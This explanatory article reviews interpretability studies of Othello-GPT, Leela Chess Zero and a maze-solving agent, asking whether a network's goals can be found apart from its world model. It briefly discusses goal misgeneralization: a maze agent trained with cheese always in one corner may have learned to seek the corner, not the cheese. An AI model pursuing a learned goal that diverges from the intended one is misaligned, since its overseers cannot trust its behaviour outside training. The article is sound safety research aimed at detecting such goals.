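# Did interpretability studies of Othello, chess and maze-solving networks separate goals from world models?

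## Three game-playing networks and the tools used to look inside them

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Games suit this work because the researcher always knows the true position and can compare it with the numbers inside the network. Between 2022 and 2024, three groups studied the internal workings of networks for the board game Othello, chess and simple mazes. Their results bear on whether researchers can find a network's goals separately from its representation of its surroundings, which matters for AI safety.

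The maze study shows why it is hard to separate goals from world models. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined an agent that walks through mazes containing a piece of cheese. They changed one of the 32,768 numbers at one stage of the network's computation, and the agent often headed for a place they had picked instead of the cheese. They call this retargeting and describe the part of the network they edited as a goal representation. But that part tracks the position of the cheese, so perhaps the agent's goal stayed the same and the edit only changed where it took the cheese to be. The agent's route can't show which explanation is right, since it walks to the new place in either case. The paper's appendix gives some support to the second explanation, because another edit, meant to weaken the pursuit of cheese, often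 has the same effect as hiding the cheese from view.

### The networks and their training

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it sandwiches. Othello-GPT receives a list of moves, but not the board, and outputs a probability for each of the 60 tiles where the next disc might go (the other four tiles are full from the start). The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so none of the moves were chosen to win. A second version learned from about 140,000 championship games, whose players were presumably trying to win, but its training task was still to predict the next move.

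Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network without the search. A policy maps what a system observes to the probabilities of its actions, and Leela's maps a chess position to a probability for every legal move. The network receives the position directly, as a set of grids that mark which piece stands on which square. Leela normally receives the preceding positions as well, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work from the current one alone, which makes it much easier to construct altered inputs for experiments.

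Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the maze agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the maze and steps in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese ended an episode and earned a reward of 10. In the version that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region during training, so heading for the cheese and heading for that corner earned almost the same reward. Good performance in training was therefore not enough to tell which of the two the agent had learned.

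| Network | What it receives | What it outputs | What training rewarded | What its study claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | A list of moves | Probabilities for the next move | Predicting the next move of a recorded game | The network holds a representation of the board and uses it to predict |
| Leela's policy network | A chess position | Probabilities for each legal move | Matching the results of searches by an earlier model | In some positions the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one |
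| Maze agent | An image of the maze | Probabilities for four steps and for staying put | Reaching the cheese | Eleven channels follow the cheese, and edits to them can partly redirect the agent |

The training column matters most for the question about goals. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, and nothing in its training made a black victory better than a white one, so it is mainly a test of whether world models form and only weak evidence about goals. The maze agent learned from reward, the setting where it is most natural to talk about goals.

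Leela's training served the purpose of winning at chess, but it is awkward to say that the network learned to win, because its own task was to reproduce the results of an earlier model's searches for winning moves. Jenner and colleagues note in their appendix that this version never trained through its own searches. It learned by supervised learning, that is, by matching answers supplied to it, in this case from the earlier model's searches. The network also has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, but the main experiments concern the choice of move.

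### Activations, layers and channels

All of these networks work in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. One complete run from input to output is a forward pass. A researcher can pause a forward pass partway through, read the activations or overwrite some of them, and then let the run finish.

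A network's design determines how its activations are laid out. Othello-GPT and Leela are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each item of its input. In Othello-GPT the items are moves, and each has 512 numbers at each of eight layers. In Leela the items are the 64 squares, and each has 768 numbers at each of 15 layers. This makes it convenient to study what Leela stores at a particular square and layer, such as h4 in the tenth layer.

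The maze agent is a convolutional network, a design made for images. Its activations form a stack of grids called channels. The layer where Mini and colleagues did most of their work, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, for a total of 32,768. Each cell of a grid corresponds roughly to a patch of the maze, so a channel that responds to some object can work like a map, with high values where the object is.

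### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. Suppose the variable is the state of tile E6 in Othello. The researcher takes the 512 numbers that Othello-GPT computes at some layer after the twentieth move of a game, gives them to the probe, and trains the probe to answer "empty", "black" or "white". The test is whether it answers correctly on games left out of its training. In the simplest case the probe is linear, and its answer is

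ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and *g* converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

A successful probe establishes only that the information is present in the activations. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows a problem from neuroscience called "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. Later stages of vision work only from those signals, so any information they extract must already be there in some form.

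A more powerful probe may compute more of the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, repeats the warning that a complex probe can infer features that the network never uses. As one safeguard, both the Othello and the chess researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does about as well on that copy, its success owes little to what the network learned.

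The random-weights check doesn't settle whether the trained network *uses* the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The probe may also have picked up a different feature that correlated with the intended one in its training data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this difficulty and adds that a probe's failure is even harder to interpret than its success, because the information may be there in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

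### Patching and steering: what happens when the activations change?

To learn whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to interfere with that information. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces some activations from one run with those from the other. Jenner and colleagues start from a chess position and make a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as a missing pawn, that spoils the best move. They then run Leela on the original position but overwrite the activations of a single square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If Leela's probability for the best move falls sharply, the output depended on something stored at that square and layer that differed between the two positions. If the probability barely changes, either the square held nothing that mattered or the network also had the same information elsewhere.

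Mini and colleagues call their version resampling. They replace the activations of a few channels with values from a different maze. If those channels affect behaviour only by encoding where the cheese is, the agent's choices should stay the same when the cheese is in the same spot in both mazes, and change when it isn't.

Patching shows that a network uses some information, at least on the inputs tested. It does not show what that information is, and what it detects depends on the choice of inputs. Two very different chess positions would produce different activations almost everywhere, so swapping them would reveal little about look-ahead (computing the present move partly from a representation of later moves). Jenner and colleagues therefore searched for changes that strongly affect Leela but barely affect a weaker network. Goals are also hard to isolate because patching replaces everything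 the patched activations carry. If a channel carried both the location of the cheese and the strength of the agent's attraction to it, resampling that channel would replace both, and a changed route would not distinguish their effects.

A steering vector is a difference between two sets of activations, which a researcher adds to or subtracts from later forward passes in order to change behaviour. Mini and colleagues make their "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with cheese, running it again on the same maze without cheese, and subtracting:

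*v* = *h*(with cheese) − *h*(without cheese).

In later passes they replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and α = −1 subtracts the vector. Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 1) when the cheese is present and (1, 1) when it is absent. The vector is then (2, 0). If a later pass produces (4, 5), subtracting the vector leaves (2, 5), and the network finishes its computation from there. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) make a closely related edit in *MetaOthello*, a study of networks trained on several variants of Othello. They take the added vector from the weights of a probe.

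Successful steering shows that one can change the network's behaviour from this layer without retraining, but it doesn't show exactly what the edit changed. The cheese vector contains every difference that the cheese makes at that layer, which could include the fact that there is cheese, its location, and any pull it exerts on the agent. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the network normally reaches its decisions this way, since a large enough edit may produce activations that no real input would. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which adds the vector at all eight layers at once and "may over-intervene".

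### World models, with and without simulation

The term "world model" has two meanings, and people do talk past each other because of it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning literature, uses it for a learned representation of an environment's dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decisions. That is a forward simulator: give it a state and an action, and it returns the next state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write such a model as two functions. An encoder turns observations into an internal state *z*ₜ, and a dynamics function *f* predicts the next one from the agent's action *a*ₜ:

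*z*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Interpretability papers usually use "world model" in a weaker sense, which is the relevant one for Othello, chess and mazes. They mean an internal representation from which one can recover the state of the game or environment, whether or not it simulates future states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who all also worked on Othello-GPT, make this definition precise in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They split a network at some layer, so that the first part computes activations from the input and the second part computes the output from those activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps them onto a simplified picture of the world (for Othello-GPT, the board), and if that picture agrees with what one would get by looking at the world directly.

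That definition is too broad on its own, so the same paper adds conditions. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Othello-GPT's board is a serious candidate because a disc can change colour several times, and the list of moves does not record these flips. Leela's input is the board, and the maze agent's input is a picture that includes the cheese, so recovering the current board or the cheese from their activations would be unremarkable. The claim about Leela therefore concerns future moves, which its input does not include. The world model must also be *causal*, meaning that it helps determine the network's output, which a probe alone can't show.

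A network may meet the weaker definition but not the stronger one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider illustrate this with a standard control problem in which a cart has to swing a pole upright. They gave the controller a perfect encoding of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of how the two would move. Probes still recovered the state perfectly as the predictions and the controller's performance got worse. Similarly, an accurate probe for the Othello board doesn't show whether the network can simulate future moves internally.

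Neither meaning of "world model" includes a preference. A simulator that perfectly predicts where every step through a maze will lead still needs something more to favour the cheese over a dead end. The weaker definition requires only a representation of the current state, so a channel that marks the cheese's location fits that definition at least as well as it fits the name "goal representation".

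## What would show that a network represents a goal and not only a prediction

To justify calling such a channel a goal representation, researchers need evidence that would be different if the channel only registered where the cheese is. The agent's behaviour can't supply that evidence, even if they observe it in every possible maze. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, though they were concerned with humans rather than networks.

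### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning run backwards: it starts from what an agent does and infers the reward that the agent is pursuing. Most methods assume that the agent pursues its reward well, apart from random slips. People go wrong in systematic ways, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann split the agent into two unknown parts. The reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner *f* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (*f*, *R*) fits an agent with policy π if

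*f*(*R*) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because *f* can be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Knowing the policy perfectly therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Three different accounts correctly predict every step of an agent that always walks to the cheese. The agent may want nothing and have a planner that sends it to the cheese regardless. It may be perfectly rational and want only to take those exact steps, with a reward of 1 for each of them and 0 for any other. Or it may want to avoid those steps, with a reward of −1 for each, and have a planner that always picks the worst available action.

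Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. A few short operations turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs, while every pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so the odd pairs are about as short as a pair can be. Sensible pairs can also be reversed. If (*f*, *R*) fits, so does (−*f*, −*R*), where −*f* does with a reward function what *f* would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants cheese and is good at reaching it from one that wants to avoid cheese and reliably fails.

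The complexity results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the odd ones, because human biases take a lot of detail to specify and people disagree about what is rational. But human behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated account of someone's biases and wishes might still be the shortest way to generate it. The problem of the mirror-image pair doesn't depend on this claim, so it remains even for a small maze agent whose biases are easy to specify.

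Watching the agent in many different mazes narrows down what it wants if the observer can assume that it is rational. Without that assumption, more observation doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could be planning against its own goals in the new mazes too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want, or about what counts as rational, that observation alone can't supply. An observer who sees the agent reach the cheese fifty times and concludes that it wants cheese has assumed that it isn't consistently acting against its own goals.

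### Beliefs trade off against values

The maze agent raises a narrower form of the problem. It is unclear whether an edit changed what the agent was seeking or where it believed that thing was. The two-part scheme obscures this difference because it puts beliefs inside the planner. Standard decision theory separates beliefs from wants. An agent gives each outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how much it wants the outcome), then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities.

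*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a philosophical paper on what would count as a belief in a language model, describes a long tradition of inferring an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices. Representation theorems prove that if the choices are consistent in certain ways, at least one combination of probabilities and utilities accounts for them, though more than one may do so. *Realism and representations in decision theory* compares representations from several variants of decision theory that all yield the same preferences, although not all are psychologically equivalent. In one variant, the utility of a prize can depend on the circumstances in which the agent gets it. Choices then reveal only the product of probability and utility, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

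Behaviour can reveal beliefs if somebody supplies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe three inferences: from a world model and a goal to a policy, from a policy and a world model to a goal, and from a policy and a goal to a world model. They prove that the last one is possible for agents that receive a goal as input and can pursue many different goals. Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two goals. Because the agent is competent, its choice carries information about which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices yield an estimate of the probability that a given action leads to a given state. Let *P* be the true probability, *n* the longest sequence of sub-goals that the agent can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The error in the estimate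 is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), that comes to 0.1. The maze agent doesn't qualify, because it receives no goal as input and its goal is what is in dispute.

### What a look inside adds

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* argues that behavioural methods fall short for language models, which may not have preferences at all, and that researchers should use their complete access to the internals instead. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in an appendix of how this could work. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She will win unless Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants the money, her algorithm estimates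 her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both algorithms produce the same call, but someone who reads the code can tell which one she is using.

They warn that this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stands for Alice's chance of winning. A trained network has no named variables. Armstrong made the same point in a later talk by drawing an agent as a diagram, with one box for knowledge and another for preferences, and then imagining the labels erased. The names could be swapped because the boxes had the same form. A listener, Daniel Filan, asked whether "preference" should mean something richer than anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed, and added that each further fact about the structure rules out some interpretations.

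In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) takes the more radical position that an agent's preferences are an interpretation an observer chooses, not a fact about the world. If so, no experiment on a network's internals could by itself settle which preferences the network has. But researchers can still ask the more modest question of whether some internal state fixes the outcomes that the network's computation favours, whether or not "preference" is the right word for that state.

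Even then, researchers may find more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits (parts of the network) could reproduce the whole network's behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's causal structure. Leela and the maze agent are far too large for such a list, so when one interpretation of a component passes an experiment, researchers usually can't know how many others would have passed too.

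### Belief edits and value edits

A belief edit is an intervention that changes what the network registers about the world and leaves its ranking of outcomes alone. A value edit changes how the network ranks outcomes and leaves what it registers about the world alone. To see when behaviour can distinguish them, imagine an agent at a fork in a maze, where one path may lead to cheese and the other leads to the corner. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the cheese is there, *u* the cheese's worth to the agent, and *c* the corner's worth. It takes the cheese path when

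*p* × *u* > *c*.

If *p* = 0.9, *u* = 10 and *c* = 5, the product *pu* is 9, which is greater than *c*, so the agent goes for the cheese. Halving *p* is a belief edit and halving *u* is a value edit. Either edit lowers *pu* to 4.5, which is less than *c*, and sends the agent to the corner, so someone watching the agent couldn't tell which number had changed.

Suppose the cheese was at location A during the edit and later appears at location B. The agent has a separate probability for each location but only one value for cheese.

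| Edit | Cheese at A | Cheese at B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9: goes for the cheese | 9: goes for the cheese |
| Halve *p* for location A | 4.5: goes to the corner | 9: goes for the cheese |
| Halve *u* | 4.5: goes to the corner | 4.5: goes to the corner |
| Halve *p* for every location | 4.5: goes to the corner | 4.5: goes to the corner |

Moving the cheese can distinguish an edit to the network's belief about one location from an edit to the value it assigns to cheese, but it can't tell us whether the edit lowered that value or made the network less confident that cheese is present at all.

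If an agent values the corner more than the cheese, making it more certain of getting the cheese won't change its choice. Suppose the cheese has a value *u* of 6 and the corner has a value of 7. If the agent's probability *p* of getting the cheese is 0.9, the product *pu* is 5.4, so it goes to the corner. Raising *p* to 1 increases the product only to 6, and the agent still goes to the corner. Doubling *u* to 12 while keeping *p* at 0.9 increases the product to 10.8, and the agent goes for the cheese.

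A real network may behave like this agent without representing *u*. If the cheese was always worth 10 and the corner always 5 during training, the rule *p* × *u* > *c* reduces to *p* > 0.5, which the network could implement with a fixed threshold in its weights. A researcher who searched its activations would then find *p* but not *u*.

### Four tests

The example suggests four tests for a component that someone proposes as a goal representation.

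One test is to run the network on the same maze twice, once when its goal is the cheese and once when its goal is the corner. A component that represents the goal should change between runs, while one that represents only the maze should stay the same. This test requires a network whose goal researchers can set, by instruction or training, as they can in some later experiments.

A component can pass this goal-swap test without representing a goal. If it stores only the next step, it will change whenever the new goal requires a different step. Researchers can control for this by using mazes in which both goals require the same step. It is harder to rule out that the component represents only the instruction, and not a goal the network is pursuing. Training a separate network for each goal removes the instruction, but the two networks may arrange their activations differently, so there may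 be no matching component to compare.

**Does the edit transfer to other locations?** A value edit made with the cheese at A should still turn the agent away from cheese at B, whereas a belief edit about A should not. But an edit to a desire tied to one location would also fail to transfer. Suppose the agent assigns cheese a separate worth at each location, 10 at both A and B, and a probability of 0.9 at each. Halving either the worth or the probability at A gives products of 4.5 at A and 9 at B, so moving the cheese can't distinguish the two edits. This seriously limits the test for the maze agent, because the cheese was always in the top-right region during training and the agent may well have learned to favour that place.

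Successful transfer also does not prove that the edit changed a value. An edit that made the agent worse at recognising cheese would make it less likely to reach the cheese everywhere, so that edit would transfer just as well.

A value edit should leave the network's information about the world intact, so the network should still assign a probability of 0.9 to cheese being at A. Researchers can check this with a probe or with another output that depends on the same information. If the agent also had to report whether there was cheese at A, a value edit would change its route but not its report. This test can detect a general loss of recognition and can also distinguish a desire tied to A from a belief about A.

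The probe has to read a layer after the edit, since an edit can't alter activations computed earlier in the same forward pass. Even there, it may read a leftover copy of the information that doesn't affect the decision. If a network outputs only its next move, there is no separate report to check. The test could also wrongly reject a genuine value edit, because what an agent notices can depend on what it wants, just as a person who no longer wants cheese may stop noticing it.

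Testing an edit in both directions can help show whether it changes the worth an agent places on the cheese (*u*) or only the probability it assigns to finding it (*p*), because probability must stay between 0 and 1 and worth has no such limits. The upward test is informative only when the agent would prefer the corner even if it were certain of the cheese, as when the cheese is worth *u* = 6 and the corner is worth *c* = 7. With *u* = 10, *c* = 5 and *p* = 0.4, the agent also goes to the corner, but raising *p* to 1 is enough to send it to the cheese. For the downward test, suppose the corner is mildly unpleasant, with *c* = −1. An agent with *p* = 0 still takes the cheese path, because 0 is greater than −1. An agent with *p* = 0.9 and *u* = −10 goes to the corner, which no reduction in *p* alone could cause if the cheese had positive worth.

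Activations aren't probabilities, so even if an activation of 2 normally corresponds to certainty, a researcher can set it to 4. It is hard to predict how the later layers will respond to an input they never received in training. They might respond to stronger evidence of cheese as they would to better cheese. Their response might also level off, so that doubling a genuine value component has no effect. Failing to get a larger effect by increasing the activation is therefore weak evidence on its own.

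### Direction of fit

All four tests assume that an edit can change what a network registers without changing what it favours, and vice versa. Philosophers often explain this separation in terms of "direction of fit". Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, introduces the idea with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the contents of the bag are wrong when it is a shopping list, but the list is wrong when it is an inventory. Desires are like the shopping list and beliefs are like the inventory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with believing, so a prediction about the future is still belief-like in this sense.

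The words on the list can be identical in both cases, so a probe that reads "cheese at A" from a network's activations recovers what is on the list but not how the network uses it. *Direction of fit*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a robot with a prior expectation about how a handshake will go and a parameter that sets how far it updates that expectation when it shakes someone's hand. The same expectation works as a desire at a low setting, where the robot doesn't update and its handshake is firm and forceful, and as a belief at a high setting, where it updates completely and its handshake is weak and passive.

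Philosophers disagree about what direction of fit is, and *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts two views. The philosopher Michael Smith describes it causally, saying that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when one perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it tends to persist. Others take it to concern the proper aims of reasoning about what is true and about what to do, and no experiment on a network measures those aims directly. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject direction of fit as an explanation of how beliefs differ from desires.

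Smith's version at least suggests an experiment, deleting the cheese from the image to see whether the internal state disappears. But if a network computes all its activations afresh from each image, none of them can persist as a desire should. A lasting desire would have to be in the weights, and a probe trained on activations could miss it.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

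Some representations may have both directions of fit. Millikan calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest example is a hen's food call to her chicks, which means both that there is food here and that they should come and eat. The call presumably moves a chick directly, without the chick forming a belief about the food, consulting its desire to eat and working out what to do.

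On Millikan's account, a single state that represents both the facts and a goal is more primitive than a belief joined to a desire. A pure belief or a pure desire is of no use to an animal until it combines the facts with a goal, which takes a capacity for inference that simple animals may lack. She therefore expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later, from states that did both jobs.

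One of Millikan's examples closely resembles the maze agent. There is evidence that honeybees have an inner map of their surroundings, and that another bee's dance leads them to mark the location of nectar on it. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation. A channel that marks the location of cheese would be one too, if the agent used it only to go there. The bee's case may be less direct than it looks, though, since Millikan notes that bees ignore a dance that points to a place where they have found a large body of water.

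The distinction between belief edits and value edits wouldn't apply to such a channel. If a researcher weakened the mark at A and the agent stopped going there, there might be no answer to whether the edit had weakened a belief that the cheese was there or a desire for it. The channel would probably fail the goal-swap and transfer tests, since it follows the cheese and has no separate setting for the agent's goal. But failing them wouldn't make it a pure belief, because it also directs action. The survival test is more useful here. If another part of the network uses the mark for some purpose besides approaching the cheese, the mark's description can be used without its direction, and the mark no longer meets Millikan's condition.

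The category of pushmi-pullyu representations is controversial. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then all representations are, given the core assumptions of theories like Millikan's, which explain what a representation means by its biological function. This would undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the category. One could instead reject those assumptions and keep the category. Someone who wants to call the channel a goal could also reply that all motivation reduces to operations that aren't themselves motivational.

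Training probably affects whether a network separates its goal from its world model. A maze-solving network can do well without tracking the cheese's worth if that worth never changes. When the cheese is only sometimes worth having, the network has to combine where the cheese is with whether to go there, and researchers have a better chance of finding a component that they can edit without changing how the network represents the maze.

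## Othello: a board representation in a network that predicts moves

Othello-GPT is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a world model researchers can find and edit in a network with no obvious goal.

### Learning legal moves from move lists

Li and colleagues gave the network 60 input symbols, one for each tile where a player can place a disc. The symbols don't encode where the tiles are, so the network has to learn that C4 lies next to B4. After the network was trained on random games, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games. The figure was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

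The network could have memorised its training games. To check, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each of the 64 tiles as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, so they tried a slightly more powerful probe with two layers:

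ŷ = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*h*)).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The table gives the share of tiles each kind of probe got wrong at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
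| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would get about half the tiles wrong. The probes on the random-weights network do better because its weights still preserve some information about which moves the players made. The extra power of the two-layer probe barely helps on that network, but it cuts the error to about one tile per board on the network trained on random games. Most of the probe's accuracy on the trained network must therefore come from something that network learned.

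### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and they want the network to continue as if the disc were black. They write down the altered board *B*′, measure the mismatch *L* between *B*′ and the probe's reading, and repeatedly nudge the activations in the direction that reduces the mismatch:

*h* ← *h* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*h*), *B*′)/∂*h*,

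where *p* is the probe and α is the size of each nudge. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Editing one layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also read unedited activations from earlier moves and can restore the original colour. The researchers therefore repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

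The researchers scored the edited network's predictions against the rules of Othello. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal ones missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions scored against the same altered boards. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are a harder test because they can't have appeared in the network's training data.

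These results satisfy the condition that a world model be causal. They are also a very clean example of a belief edit, because the edit changes which disc the network represents on E6, and the network then predicts moves from the new board in the same way as it did from the old one.

### "Mine" is the player to move

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, by Nanda, found that the network represented each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The failure of the linear probes had suggested a more complicated representation. Nanda found the simpler one after noticing a neuron that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same pattern with the colours reversed on even-numbered moves.

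Suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on F5 belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc that stays on F5 produces +1, −1, +1, −1 as the turns alternate. A linear probe trained to detect "mine" can therefore use the sign of the activation, but one trained to detect "black" gets no consistent signal from it. Nanda speculates that the two-layer probes had worked by combining this activation with another that recorded whose turn it was.

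Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea on the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for linear probes for black and white. Adding a probe's direction to the activations at each layer also edited the board, without the repeated nudging. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against about 2.7 with no edit.

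"Mine" is the researchers' label for the mover's discs, and it does not represent a goal of owning squares. A move in Othello is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from an empty tile to one of the mover's own discs, so legality depends on which discs belong to the mover, not on their color. Coding the board this way lets the network use one rule to predict both players' moves. Every "mine" becomes "yours" when the turn passes, so if the label expressed a desire for discs, that desire would switch between black and white each turn.

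A study from the University of Chicago supports this reading. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network and a probe that identifies whose turn is next with over 99% accuracy. When Baldwin reversed that signal in an early layer, the network rebuilt its board with the ownership of the discs largely swapped, and mostly predicted the other side's legal moves. The rebuilt board contained some mistakes, and in the example Baldwin shows, the network also predicted two erroneous moves. The network's "mine" label depends on whose turn it is, as one would expect of a fact about the game.

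### Random games leave no playing goal to find

The random games have no players who are trying to win, or to do anything else. If a position has *N* legal moves and each is equally likely, the best possible prediction is

*P*(move) = 1/*N* for each legal move, and 0 for every other move.

A move that takes a corner gets the same probability as one that lets the opponent take it. With five legal moves, each should get 0.2, and a network that gave the strongest move 0.6 would predict worse. Training therefore penalizes any preference among legal moves.

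*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, describes a possible effect of this pressure. The researchers found neurons that respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. When they switched off such neurons in the last layer, the probability of the corresponding move rose by an average of 15%. The neurons apparently lower the probability of legal moves, and the researchers hypothesise that they do so because the training data reward an even spread. If so, part of the last layer keeps the network from favouring one legal move over another.

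One could still say that the network has the goal of predicting legal moves. Li and colleagues remark that, from pictures of which tiles matter to its predictions, "an experienced Othello player might be able to guess its goal". This is an observer's description of what the whole network does. The goal would be the same in every position of every game, so no activation would need to change with it. Researchers would therefore have nothing to detect with a probe or to edit, whereas they can locate and alter the network's representation of the board.

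### The championship version

The championship games are a better place to look for a goal, because their players were presumably trying to win. Li and colleagues compared the two versions with "latent saliency maps". They take the network's most probable move, edit the represented state of one tile, and record how much the probability of that move falls:

*S*(tile) = *P*(move before the edit) − *P*(move after the edit).

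Repeating this for every tile gives a map of what the prediction depends on. In the version trained on random games, the high values fall almost exactly on the tiles that make the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, those tiles usually matter too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues take this to show that the championship network has learned to make strategically good moves, since expert play depends on features of the whole board.

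This is plausible, but the maps are weaker evidence than they look. They depend on edits made with the championship version's probes, which misclassify about six tiles per board even at the best layer. An edit aimed at one tile may therefore disturb others, and some of the spread in the maps could be noise. The championship version was also trained on far fewer games, so the two networks differ in more than whether the players in their training games had a strategy.

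Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, provide a fairer comparison, at least for legal moves. They trained seven kinds of language model on the two sets of games. With 20,000 games from either set and no pretraining on language, all seven made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random ones. GPT-2's error rates were 17.7% and 26.8%, respectively. Strategic games don't seem to make the rules harder to learn, and the original championship version may have had a worse board representation mainly because it had less data. However, each model was tested on new games of the kind it had trained on, and championship games probably resemble one another more than random games do.

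Even if the maps show sensitivity to strategy, predicting the move of someone who wants to win is different from aiming to win. Suppose 70% of experts in some position play a natural-looking move that loses, and 30% find the winning one. A perfect predictor gives the losing move a probability of 0.7. A player that aimed to win and could see both outcomes would choose the winning move. The network also trains on the losers' moves in championship games as well as the winners'.

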